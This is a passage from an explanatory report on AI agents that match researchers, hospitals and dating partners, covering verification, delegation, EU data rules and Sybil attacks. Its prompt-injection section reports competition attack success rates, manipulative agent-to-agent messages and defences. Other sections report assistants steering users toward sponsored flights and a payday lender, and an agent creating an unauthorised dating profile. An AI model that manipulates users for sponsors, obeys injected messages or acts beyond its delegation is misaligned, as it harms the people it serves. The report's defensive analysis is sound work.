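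The models reacted very differently to a successful attestation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The environment and the attestations were simulated, and each test scored a single reply, so a model that answered cautiously might have shared more later. Still, an agent that withholds information in a secure environment loses the benefit of that security, and it is easy to deceive an agent that shares information because of an unproven claim. Ordinary software should check the attestation and load the secret only if the check succeeds, so that the model doesn't have to judge whether the environment is safe.

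Bottazzi and Park had first built a prototype for relationships, in which two people would see each other's relevant profile details only if the agents found them compatible. They stopped using it as a test because the profiles differed too much for them to score the results consistently.

### A model as the trusted intermediary

In the NDAI design, each side has its own agent in the protected environment. Shumailov and colleagues instead propose a single model that both sides trust as a neutral intermediary. The parties agree in advance on the model, its instructions, what they may submit and what answers it may give. The model must keep no memory of earlier uses, have no way to send information out beyond its agreed answers, and be good enough at the task.

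In one of their examples, which would suit the biologist, research groups submit descriptions of their current projects, and the model outputs only whether any of them compete. She could find out whether another group is studying the same question without either group revealing its genes. Private set intersection would work poorly here, because two groups can describe the same project in different words.

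Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the system needs a limit on questions, just as the patient count does.

Running a language model entirely under encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Duddu and He report that current methods take hundreds of seconds for each token (a word or part of a word). A 100-word answer would take several hours. A model in a trusted execution environment is far faster, but its guarantee is weaker because it depends partly on how the model behaves.

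Shumailov and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, could check solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, which has exact rules. It was right only 35% of the time. They noticed that models more often wrote correct code for checking the puzzle, so a sensible intermediary would leave exact calculations to ordinary software and use the model to interpret text.

Protected hardware also doesn't stop a model from repeating a secret in its answer. To address this, Duddu and He trained a model to avoid repeating sensitive inputs and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that would indirectly reveal those inputs. In one of their examples, three parties hold lists of medicines such as warfarin and naproxen, and the system names the classes of drug they share without naming any medicine. Duddu and He report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other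 tasks.

The hospitals could use such a system to check whether their definitions of relapse agree, even if those are buried in doctors' notes. But the system is still a proof of concept, so they should begin with the written definitions, which contain no patient data.

### When the data are false

All these methods can perform a calculation correctly even when the data is false. A hospital might invent patients to earn authorship of the paper, or confuse kilograms with pounds. The other hospital can check the data in several ways.

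| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of records | Missing values, wrong units and impossible dates | Invented patients who look plausible | Exposes the sampled records |
| Test on held-out patients | Data that make predictions worse or no better | False data that happen to fit | Needs a protected place to run |
| Audit against original files | Invented patients and copying errors | Mistakes in the original files | Staff time |
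| Penalty in the contract | Nothing by itself, but discourages cheating | Honest mistakes | Someone has to prove a breach |

The hospital that receives the sample should choose the records in it from a list the other side has already fixed. Otherwise, the other side will pick its best records. In a large dataset where 5% of records are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record. Sampling works badly for rare diseases because the datasets are small. If two of 30 records are wrong, the hospital has to see 23 of the 30 for the same chance of finding an error.

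In a *held-out test*, the first hospital sets aside some of its own patients' records. It then builds two models to predict an outcome such as relapse, one from its remaining records and one from those records plus the second hospital's data, and compares how well they predict outcomes for the patients it set aside. This can happen inside a trusted execution environment, so the first hospital never sees the second's records. The second hospital must not see the test records, or it could invent data that fits those records.

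With ten test patients, one correct prediction changes the accuracy by ten percentage points, so only a large difference would be good evidence. Setting aside a different group each time until all 40 patients have been used for testing reduces this to 2.5 points. Good data can also fail the test. If the second hospital treats mostly children, its records may make predictions worse for the first hospital's adults and still be valuable for the study.

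Only an audit can confirm that the patients exist. An outside auditor could choose five at random and compare their records with the original files. The penalty for inventing patients should depend on the chance of being caught. If inventing them would save a hospital €20,000 and an audit would catch it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to exceed €80,000 to deter this. The contract should waive the penalty for mistakes that a hospital reports itself, since otherwise hospitals will hide them.

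For 70 records, the held-out test and a short audit would probably be enough. A random sample adds little when the analysis software can check units and dates without showing anyone the records.

European rules will add another source of information, a label describing a dataset's quality and usefulness. The QUANTUM project is designing a common version, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. *Landscape analysis towards data quality and utility labelling* (2026) examined how European institutions currently assess their data, to inform that design. A label would help an agent compare datasets, but it doesn't replace an audit, because the hospital that holds the data also provides the label.

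### European rules in late 2026

A company that introduces hospitals so they can share data may count as a *data intermediary* under the EU's Data Governance Act. The act requires such companies to notify the authorities and forbids them from using the data for their own purposes. A matching service covered by the act therefore couldn't train its own products on the hospitals' records.

The European Commission has proposed looser rules for data intermediaries as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The law firm Taylor Wessing says voluntary registration would replace compulsory notification, and only registered companies could call themselves recognised intermediaries. The proposal would also move the rules into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

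The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes an April draft of their text that required intermediaries to offer fair and non-discriminatory access, including on price. That would matter to a small hospital competing with a drug company for introductions. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament's position is due in February, with negotiations to follow. The existing duty to notify applies until those negotiations finish.

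The Council's text would also clarify when coded data count as personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same records may be personal data for the organisation that holds the key to the codes but not for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. If the second hospital replaced names with codes and sent its records to the first, the first could compare dates and test results with its own files and might recognise patients whom both hospitals had treated.

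The European Health Data Space, a regulation on sharing health records, has been in force since March 2025 and applies in stages between 2027 and 2031, according to ICT&health's *EHDS*. From 2029, hospitals will have to describe their datasets every year, and researchers will be able to search the descriptions in national and European catalogues, according to SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health ministry's shared services agency. A draft regulation described by Digital Policy Alert would require the catalogues to be machine-readable and use a common format, so agents should be able to search them too. The catalogues will list the data a hospital has but, like agent cards, not the kind of partner it wants.

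A hospital will also lose some of its freedom to refuse to share data. According to a flyer for data holders by SPMS (2025), researchers will apply to a public *health data access body*, and if it grants a permit, the hospital must supply the data, normally within three months of the body's request. Patients can opt out. Mondaq's *The European Union Health Data Space* points out that the EU's general data protection rules continue to apply.

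Researchers will analyse the data in secure environments. Officials are still working out when an AI model trained there may be taken out, according to ICT&health's *EHDS gaat van Europese regels naar uitvoering in de praktijk*.

The first hospital may get the records with a permit, but the second hospital's doctors still wouldn't have to explain why the number of relapses doubled in 2019. For a disease with 66 known patients, the hospitals will probably still want to find each other and agree to work together.

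## Verifying the other party

Suppose the first hospital gets a message from an agent that claims to represent a second hospital with 30 suitable patients. The numbers are plausible, but a data broker could have produced the message in a few seconds. The first hospital needs answers to four separate questions, because good evidence on one may not answer the others.

| Question | Evidence that helps | What remains unproved |
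|---|---|---|
| Does the counterparty exist, and does it appear only once? | Proof of personhood for people, an official register for organisations | Whether that person or organisation is honest |
| Did it authorise this agent? | A signed delegation with limits and an end date | Whether the agent will stay within the limits |
| Are its claims true? | Credentials, published work, references | Anything the issuer or referee didn't check |
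| Will it keep its word? | Past conduct, a contract, a deposit | How it will behave when it has more to gain by cheating |

A colleague who introduces two people more or less answers all four questions at once, because he knows them both and would be embarrassed if one cheated the other. An agent that finds a stranger in a registry has to find the answer to each one separately.

### Two profiles on MoltMatch

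Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, signed up for OpenClaw, a tool that lets people give an AI agent tasks over WhatsApp or Telegram. He wanted to see what it could do, so he told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent made him a dating profile on MoltMatch and started screening potential dates. The news agency AFP reported the case in February 2026, and the story appears in The Straits Times' *When machines do the flirting*.

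The profile described Luo as a person who would build someone a custom AI tool and then take them on a midnight ride to look at the city lights. Luo, who had no matches yet, told AFP that he was looking for love, but he hadn't asked the agent to look for it, and he didn't think the profile showed who he really was.

Programmers built MoltMatch.com as an experiment, and a company called Nectar AI then made its own version, Moltmatch.xyz. AFP found that the third "most wanted" person on Moltmatch.xyz, with nine matches, was "June Wu". The profile's photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She had not consented to the use of her pictures and wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought someone had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her photographs. Nectar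 AI, Moltmatch.xyz and X did not reply to AFP.

Luo was a real person, but he had not authorised the agent to look for dates. Permission to use "other platforms" arguably covered a dating site, which is a good reason to write permissions more precisely. The profile's accuracy was also doubtful, since Luo didn't recognise himself in it.

The other profile failed on existence, because June Wu apparently did not exist, and on truth, because the photographs showed someone else. It might have passed a check on authorisation because, if Chun is right, whoever ran the fake account deliberately put the agent to work. Neither case shows whether anyone would keep a promise, because AFP describes no date or deal that followed.

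Requiring a living person behind every account would not have stopped either profile, because Luo is a living person and so, presumably, is whoever used Chong's photographs. Asking Luo to confirm his profile would have stopped that one, and comparing Chong's photographs with a live picture of the account's owner would have stopped the other.

### One person with many profiles

In a *Sybil attack*, one actor uses many false identities to gain influence or matches. In a registry of researchers, the attacker could get around a cap on requests, write their own references or fill other people's shortlists with fake profiles.

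Moltbook had almost no safeguards for verifying who was behind an account. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that in early 2026 the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions more with a short program. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

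The average Moltbook owner had 88 agents. That is harmless if everyone knows the agents have the same owner, but it becomes a problem when a site treats each one as a separate person. If such a site had limited each person to five requests a week, the average owner could have sent 440.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to limit each person to one account without learning who they are.

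1. She proves to an issuer, such as a government office, that she is a real person. This step has an offline part, such as turning up in person or presenting a physical document. The issuer gives her one credential at most.
2. When she joins the registry, her phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the registry she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. Her phone also produces a pseudonym that belongs only to that registry. If she tries to join again, the same pseudonym comes up and the registry refuses.
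4. On a dating site she has a different pseudonym. The two sites can't link her accounts, even if they work together with the issuer.

The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or to break modern cryptography. It also makes bans effective. Shahidi and colleagues point out that requiring a login doesn't do this, because a banned person can open another account.

Adler and colleagues favour having several credential issuers so that people have a choice. Someone might then get one credential from each and use them to set up, say, five profiles, which would do much less damage than five thousand.

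The hospitals need a different check from individuals, because iris scans and birth certificates can't verify an organisation. An official register can confirm that a hospital exists, and a sender's control of the hospital's web domain is some evidence that the message came from the hospital.

### Authorising an agent

Even if the biologist has proved that she exists, a statistician can't tell whether an agent using her name works for her. Many people currently give an agent their own password, which makes it hard to tell whether the person or the agent took a particular action.

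*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the existing systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The method uses three signed files called tokens.

1. The biologist logs in with an identity provider, such as Google. The provider issues a *user token* with information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The *agent token* contains an identifier for this particular agent and can describe what it is able to do and where it is weak.
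3. She signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two by their digital fingerprints. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. Her agent presents the tokens. The statistician's agent checks the signatures, the end date and any withdrawal, and then whether the delegation covers what her agent is proposing.

Her delegation might permit the agent to search one registry and exchange messages until 1 March, but not to agree on authorship. If Luo had signed a delegation that named only Moltbook, a dating site that required a delegation would have refused his agent. But MoltMatch would have had to ask for the delegation, and a site trying to grow quickly has little reason to turn agents away.

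The separate identifier for the agent is useful when something goes wrong. In AFP's report, David Krueger of the University of Montreal asked whether a misbehaving agent was badly designed or was following its user's instructions. A record of which agent acted and what its user had permitted would help answer that. The identifier would also let a registry block one faulty agent without banning its owner.

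South and colleagues warn against writing an agent's limits only in ordinary language. An instruction such as "Don't share anything sensitive" leaves the model to decide what is sensitive, and another agent can try to persuade it to share more. Ordinary software can enforce an exact rule, such as "no access to the folder with unpublished results". South and colleagues suggest that people describe the limits in their own words, that a language model turn these into exact rules, and that people approve the rules before they apply. People may still overlook errors in the translated rules.

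Asking for approval at every step does not solve the problem. In *Back to the Future*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, Fisher (2026) warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, a Japanese account of the post, NIST gives the example of a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance and an agent may not deviate from.

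An organisation also has to keep its agents from exceeding a shared limit. Suppose the second hospital lets its agents commit up to €10,000 in total to preparing data. If two agents check the budget at the same moment, both see €10,000 available and can together commit more than that. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves the money before issuing a single-use credential. The protocol also checks agents against the same record of decision-making authority that applies to employees, which helps when a doctor has authorised an agent to do something she had no authority to agree to herself.

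Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal can be responsible for an act she never permitted if a reasonable outsider would think her agent had permission. South and colleagues also cite a case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. It is uncertain how courts will apply these ideas to more independent agents. A biologist whose agent offers first authorship without permission will be in a better position if the statistician could have seen from the delegation that the agent had no right to offer it.

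### Qualifications, references and reputation

A delegation shows that Dr Reyes sent the agent, but his claims about himself need other evidence. For a degree, he can use a *signed credential*, which is a short statement that his university signs with a secret key and gives to him. The biologist's agent checks the signature with the university's public key. Reyes also proves that he controls a key named in the credential, so that someone who copied the file can't use it. With some formats he can reveal only the subject of the degree and leave out his date of birth.

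Like the signature on an agent card, the university's signature shows who made the statement, not whether Reyes is any good with missing data.

Anyone who steals a signing key can use it to forge signatures. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors forged login tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US government agency. NIST's advice includes limiting how long tokens last, being able to revoke them and logging their use.

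References can cover things a degree doesn't, such as whether Reyes answers email. But a person can write his own references under false identities, so the biologist's agent shouldn't rely on names Reyes supplies. It could instead pick a co-author from one of his published papers and write to the address on the co-author's university page.

Reputation is the usual evidence that someone will keep their word, but it works only if a cheat can't easily start again with a new account. Suppose a good record brings a freelance statistician €2,000 a year in extra work, and cheating one client would gain him €1,500. If he can't escape his bad record, he loses more than that within a year. If he can open a new account and rebuild his reputation in three months, he loses €500 and comes out €1,000 ahead. This is why Shahidi and colleagues want to attach reputation to verified identities.

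A good record in small jobs is weak evidence about large ones. Someone could complete 30 jobs worth €50 each and then disappear with a €20,000 grant. Whoever controls an account can also use its record, even if someone else earned it. Wiz found that Moltbook had left the secret keys of every agent exposed, including those of agents with high "karma", the site's reputation score. An attacker could have posted and sent messages as any of them, including one with more than 500,000 points.

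### Standards and adoption in 2026

Most of the parts needed to verify the other party exist, but no common system yet joins them for matchmaking. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a draft plan for agent identity in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and received more than 600 responses. On 27 October it published ten principles for designing such systems.

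According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It still has to run demonstrations and publish a detailed practice guide.

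Companies have made more progress on verifying agents that shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates that tie a user's permission to the contents of a particular transaction. *Provable Authority* reports that OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for agents' checkouts and that Visa has one that identifies agents to merchants. These are useful when an agent buys a train ticket, but proposing to write a paper together doesn't involve a purchase, so a matching service would have to define its own permissions, such as "may discuss authorship".

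The best-known proof of personhood comes from World, a project backed by Sam Altman. A spherical device called the Orb scans a person's iris and converts the scan into an anonymous identifier. In April 2026, World and Tinder announced that they would extend a Japanese trial to other markets, including the United States, letting users display a badge that marks them as human. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s ‘World’ verification project to help Tinder, Zoom users* reports that World also announced a way to delegate a World ID to an agent, reportedly developed with the login company Okta. By October, World was offering banks tools that include checks on AI agents, as Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

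About 18 million people had signed up for World ID, an eye-scanning project, by April, according to a WIRED figure cited in InsideHook's *Does the Future of Dating Apps Involve Retinal Scans?* (2026). That is a small share of the people who use dating and job sites, so a site that required a World ID would lose most of its users.

### Exclusion, privacy and rented identities

Some people can't get a credential or choose not to. A refugee may have no valid documents, and someone in a small town may live hours from the nearest Orb. If every dating site and job board relied on one issuer, a mistake by that issuer could shut a person out of all of them. Adler and colleagues list equal access and limits on issuers' power among the problems designers have to manage. Accepting several kinds of proof helps. A research registry could also let two established members vouch for a newcomer, who would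 start with a lower cap on requests.

South and colleagues' system builds on existing logins, so the identity provider can see which services an agent contacts and might learn that an employee is looking for another job. Credentials that people hold themselves avoid this privacy problem because the other party can check them without asking the provider, but there is less tested software for renewing and withdrawing them.

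Biometric systems raise a different worry, since people can't change their irises as they would a leaked password. World says the Orb collects only images of the eyes and face and doesn't need a name. Thailand's government nevertheless ordered World in 2025 to delete data from the country, arguing that offering cryptocurrency in return for scans was illegal.

The hardest objection to answer is that people can rent out their identities. A credential proves that some person obtained it, but that person may have rented it to a stranger for €50. A fraudster who earns €300 from a false profile would still make money. But a thousand profiles would now require a thousand willing people and cost €50,000 instead of next to nothing. That should stop most spam but not a careful fraud against one rich victim.

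Delegation could make rented credentials harder to spot. To a site, a person whose own agent uses her credential looks much like a person who has rented it to someone else's agent. The site can ask for a new live face check before a first meeting, and the person renting out her credential would have to be available to take it. She could cooperate, but the fraudster would have to pay her more.

### How false profiles reach the shortlist

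A check that catches most false profiles can still leave a troublesome number among the candidates that matter. Suppose 2% of a registry's 10,000 profiles are false, and its check catches 95% of them but wrongly rejects 3% of the real ones.

| | Before the check | Rejected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Real | 9,800 | 294 | 9,506 |

Only about one remaining profile in 950 is false. But someone who invents a profile can write exactly what searchers want. If each false profile is 50 times likelier than a real one to reach a shortlist, the false share of the shortlist is

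(10 × 50) / (10 × 50 + 9,506) = 5%

With five names on it, the biologist's shortlist has about a 23% chance of including at least one false profile.

This assumes that a false profile is 50 times as likely to be shortlisted as the average real one, which isn't extreme. If the average real profile has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of making a given shortlist of five, a false one needs only about a 1 in 40 chance. Without the check, false profiles would fill half the shortlist, so the check is well worth having.

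The result depends heavily on the check catching 95% of false profiles. Fraudsters learn what a check tests for, and if it came to catch only 70% of their profiles, 60 would remain and make up 24% of the shortlist. A stricter check would catch more but would also reject more real people. Even with only 3% of real people rejected, the rejected group contains 294 real people and 190 false profiles, so the registry needs a quick way for people to appeal.

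A second check on the shortlist takes much less work than a stricter check on everyone, because it covers five people instead of 10,000. If it were as accurate as the first check and its errors were independent, it would reduce the share of false entries on the shortlist from 5% to about 0.3%. A short video call or a message to a known co-author uses different evidence from a document check. Repeating the document check wouldn't achieve the same reduction, because a forgery that passed once will probably pass again.

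### Messages that try to take over an agent

A real, authorised counterparty can still attack with prompt injection, as some of the fictional businesses in Magentic Marketplace did. This works because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the other agent's messages as text, with no reliable boundary between them. An injected message might make the biologist's agent reveal her unpublished result, drop the other candidates or accept bad terms.

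*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that tested how often AI agents resist attacks. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, both through planted text and by asking directly. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and every model failed repeatedly. With a selected set of the attacks, one attempt was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough to produce close to 100% for most models.

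*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers only attacks hidden in outside material such as emails and documents. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A 0.5% success rate can still be a risk because an attacker can try again. If 100 attempts each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the competition's rates include many experiments that were never likely to work. But an attacker can reuse a successful message, and some of the strategies in the competition worked on 21 of its 41 target behaviours and on several families of models. Newer models have replaced these two, but the newer models' results on older tests wouldn't show that nobody can find a message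 that works on them.

An attack can look like ordinary conversation, without strange formatting or an order to ignore earlier instructions. In the privacy tests by Gomaa and colleagues, the service provider's agent also made 253 attempts to get the user's agent to do something harmful or buy something unnecessary. In one scenario, it suggested cancelling a fertility appointment to reduce the stress of house hunting. The provider's agent often cited a "standard protocol" and usually waited until the second or third turn, after the two agents had begun to cooperate. The user's agent had no way to check such claims against a trusted source.

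When planning travel, GPT-5 gave in to 55% of these attempts and Claude Haiku 3.5 to 2%. Haiku completed only 64% of the required plan, so some of its resistance may have come from doing less. But Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to 4% and completed 94%, which suggests that an agent can resist these attempts and still be useful.

Filters that look for suspicious wording do badly against plausible messages. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's filters on 8,400 emails. The suspicious version of an email differed from the harmless one only by a clause that claimed some authority. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59.

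Blocking all influence from outside text wouldn't work either. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay Alice but doesn't know her account number, so it has to read the number somewhere and act on it. The biologist's agent likewise has to believe some of what a statistician tells it, or there would be no point in asking.

Some defences help with part of the problem. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six cooperating agents. Signing each message and recording its origin reduced the success rate of attacks passed between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Cleaning messages as they entered or left an agent reduced the success rate of indirect injection from 43% to 9.5%. Signatures stop an outsider from posing as one of the biologist's own agents, but they don't stop a hostile statistician from sending an attack under his own signature.

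It is safer to assume that some attacks will work and to limit what the agent can do. The agent that talks to strangers should have no access to her mailbox, calendar or money, just as it has none to her unpublished result. Moltmatch.xyz partly did this by allowing agents only to swipe, match, message and tip, according to Chun. Tipping presumably sends money, so a dating agent would be safer without it.

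### Checks that grow with the stakes

A check is worth making if it takes less time or money than it is likely to save. Suppose 5% of shortlisted candidates are false. If a false candidate wastes a half-hour call, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes per candidate, which justifies little more than automatic checks. If a partner is about to receive €200,000 in shared funds, the same 5% means an expected loss of up to €10,000, and several days of checking would be reasonable.

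| Next step | What someone could lose | Checks to add |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange messages | A few minutes | The registry has checked that the account is its owner's only one, and the agent has a valid delegation |
| Hold a first call | Half an hour and some privacy | The principal personally confirms interest and appears on video |
| Share an unpublished result | The chance to publish first | Confirm his employer, contact a co-author and sign a confidentiality agreement |
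| Start a joint project | Months of work | Agree on authorship in writing and do a small piece of work together first |
| Share funds or data | Money, or patients' privacy | Check the official register and who may sign, sign a contract, and require two people to approve each release |

The biologist should finish each row before she takes that step. Most candidates will drop out in the first two rows, so she may have to contact only one or two co-authors. For a first date, it is also sensible to meet in a public place, because a verified person can still be dangerous.

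The result of a check can also go out of date. A statistician may change jobs or withdraw his agent's permission afterwards, or someone else may take over his account. The agent should therefore check the delegation again before each new step, and ordinary software should block the step if the delegation has lapsed.

Before the hospitals share records, someone at the first hospital should look up the second's main telephone number in an official directory, call it, and ask for the person who signed the agreement. The number in the agent's message might lead back to the data broker.

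## Checking one's own agent

The biologist can confirm that Dr Reyes exists, write to his co-author and ring his department, but she won't learn from these checks why her agent shortlisted him. The agent may have chosen him because he is the best of 8,000 candidates, or because he works for a consultancy that pays the agent's supplier for introductions.

A user has to find out whose interests her agent serves and whether its introductions are any good. An agent that favours paying candidates may still find her someone better than she would have found alone, but a loyal agent may judge people badly.

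### Who supplies the agent

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a platform from agents that the platform supplies. They call the second kind "bowling-shoe" agents, presumably because bowling alleys lend their customers shoes.

If the biologist brings her own agent, it can search several registries with the same profile, and each registry gets only what the agent shares. It is also more likely to follow her preferences. But she has to pay for it and keep it working, and a registry may slow its access or block it. The agent may also have less information than a registry. For example, it can find that a statistician calls himself available, but only the registry has a record that he ignored his last 15 requests.

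The registry's own agent can use such records and takes almost no effort to set up. However, Shahidi and colleagues warn that it may steer users towards whatever benefits the platform, overlook options elsewhere and be hard to inspect. The agent is also hard to leave, since the biologist might lose her profile and all the feedback she has given. Platforms gain from supplying an agent because they learn from its use and can profit from steering users. But they have to pay for the computing, and people may avoid an agent they don't trust.

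Few people will build their own agent, so even an agent that represents only one person will usually come from a company that may sell advertising or favour its other products. Whichever agent a person chooses, she should ask how its supplier makes money.

### What the supplier earns money from

Human agents often take a percentage of the deal. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less power to charge high prices, because copying software costs almost nothing. Suppliers may fund AI agents with advertising, bundle them with phones or delivery services, or charge a subscription plus a fee for heavy use. Payment affects an agent's recommendations through the company that trains it, writes its instructions and decides how to rank candidates, since the software itself gains nothing from a fee.

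| Who pays, and for what | What earns the supplier more | What the principal may get |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, per introduction | More introductions | Ten weak candidates instead of two good ones |
| The principal, per successful match | Quick agreements | An easy partner instead of a better one |
| The principal, per month | Longer searches | Just enough promising names to keep her subscribed |
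| Candidates or advertisers | Introductions to whoever pays | A warm description of a sponsored candidate |

Suppose the supplier earns €500 when the biologist agrees to work with someone. Statistician A has a 60% chance of reaching an agreement with her, and the collaboration would be worth 20 working days to her. Statistician B has a 30% chance, but working with him would be worth 60 days. B is the better prospect for her, with an expected value of 18 days compared with 12 for A, but the supplier expects to earn €300 from introducing A and only €150 from introducing B.

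Paying later can correct this. If 40% of collaborations like A's last six months and 90% of those like B's do, a €500 fee payable at six months is worth €120 for A and €135 for B. The supplier then also does better by recommending B. But it has to wait for its money and may lose it for reasons it can't control, such as an illness, so it will probably charge more.

A subscription has the opposite fault. At €10 a month, the service earns €10 from a search that succeeds in the first month and €120 from one that takes a year. This matters less for the hospitals, which will need other partners later and would keep subscribing to a service that worked. The biologist has little money and will be tempted by an agent that is free to use, but candidates and advertisers would then have to pay for it.

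### Experiments on steering

In experiments, hidden instructions easily changed what assistants recommended. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a test by Wu and colleagues in which a travel site's assistant helps someone get to Mumbai. The assistant's instructions named three airlines that sponsored the site. The assistant could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another airline's flight on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, with rates for individual models from 17% to 81%.

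Some models interfered even after the user had chosen. When the user asked to book the cheaper airline, the ten models brought up the sponsored flight 42% of the time, usually without clearly disclosing the sponsorship. In a test with a user in financial distress, they promoted a sponsoring payday lender in 96% of trials.

Most of the ten models are small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best assistants of late 2026. The rates are also easy to get wrong. In an early version of the flight test, the model that classified the answers ran out of space before it gave a classification, which made the sponsored rate appear to be 4.7%.

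Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight in only 1.0% of trials. The biologist could likewise ask for a table that shows how each candidate meets her requirements, what evidence supports this and whether anyone has paid for the introduction. But the travel assistant had only two flights to compare, while a fair table of five statisticians can still omit the best one. The biologist should therefore sometimes give the same request to an agent from a different supplier and compare the lists.

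People often follow such recommendations without noticing that they are being steered. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot. They marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
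|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot placed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The first two rows did not differ statistically significantly, so the large effect came from persuasion, not from the chat format. Labels didn't significantly reduce this effect. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them without a label, and 15% did when it hid its intent. This subtler persuasion was less useful to the sponsor, however, because it swayed fewer people.

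The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices, but not that the buyers were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were about as good as the others, and people were about as likely to keep their book rather than take $1. Maier and colleagues' flight results are better evidence that models will recommend something worse for the user.

Neither experiment involved looking for a collaborator. The biologist will talk to a statistician before committing, which gives her a chance to notice a poor recommendation. But it might take her a month to discover that one statistician is half as good as another, whereas she can compare the prices of two flights at once.

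In an organisation, the person who instructs an agent may also have interests of her own. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a test in which cancelling a research programme would save $75,000, lifting a company's projected income just above a target and earning its chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Models could mention the bonus and treat it as a business reason rather than a conflict of interest. A hospital's agent might similarly favour the partner that offers the head of department first authorship, even if another partner has better records. The choice should therefore need approval from someone who gains nothing from it.

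### Unequal treatment of candidates

An agent can serve the person it represents and still treat candidates unfairly. It may rank a statistician lower for having a woman's name or a foreign one. It may also prefer profiles that resemble its own writing, as ChatGPT did when grading students' cover letters.

AI can also reduce unfair treatment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compared AI and human interviewers for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human. These figures measure only what applicants perceived. Applicants can notice a rude question but not an unfair ranking, because they never see how the agent ranked anyone else.

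The registry could check for unfair rankings with *paired tests*, submitting the same profile twice with only the name changed. Suppose it tests 200 profiles, and the agent treats both versions alike in 172 pairs, shortlists only the version with a man's name in 20, and shortlists only the version with a woman's name in 8. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 4% of the time. The registry could test for a preference for AI-written text in the same way, by having a model reword a profile without adding any facts.

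Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because a career break, university or language listed in a profile can still reveal sex or ethnicity. The principal's preferences can also exclude groups indirectly. If the biologist lives in Europe, her preference for a similar time zone lowers the ranking of most people in Asia. She should check whether such a preference matters enough to keep.

Human review is another common safeguard. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. Better reactions are valuable, but they aren't evidence that the managers corrected the AI's mistakes.

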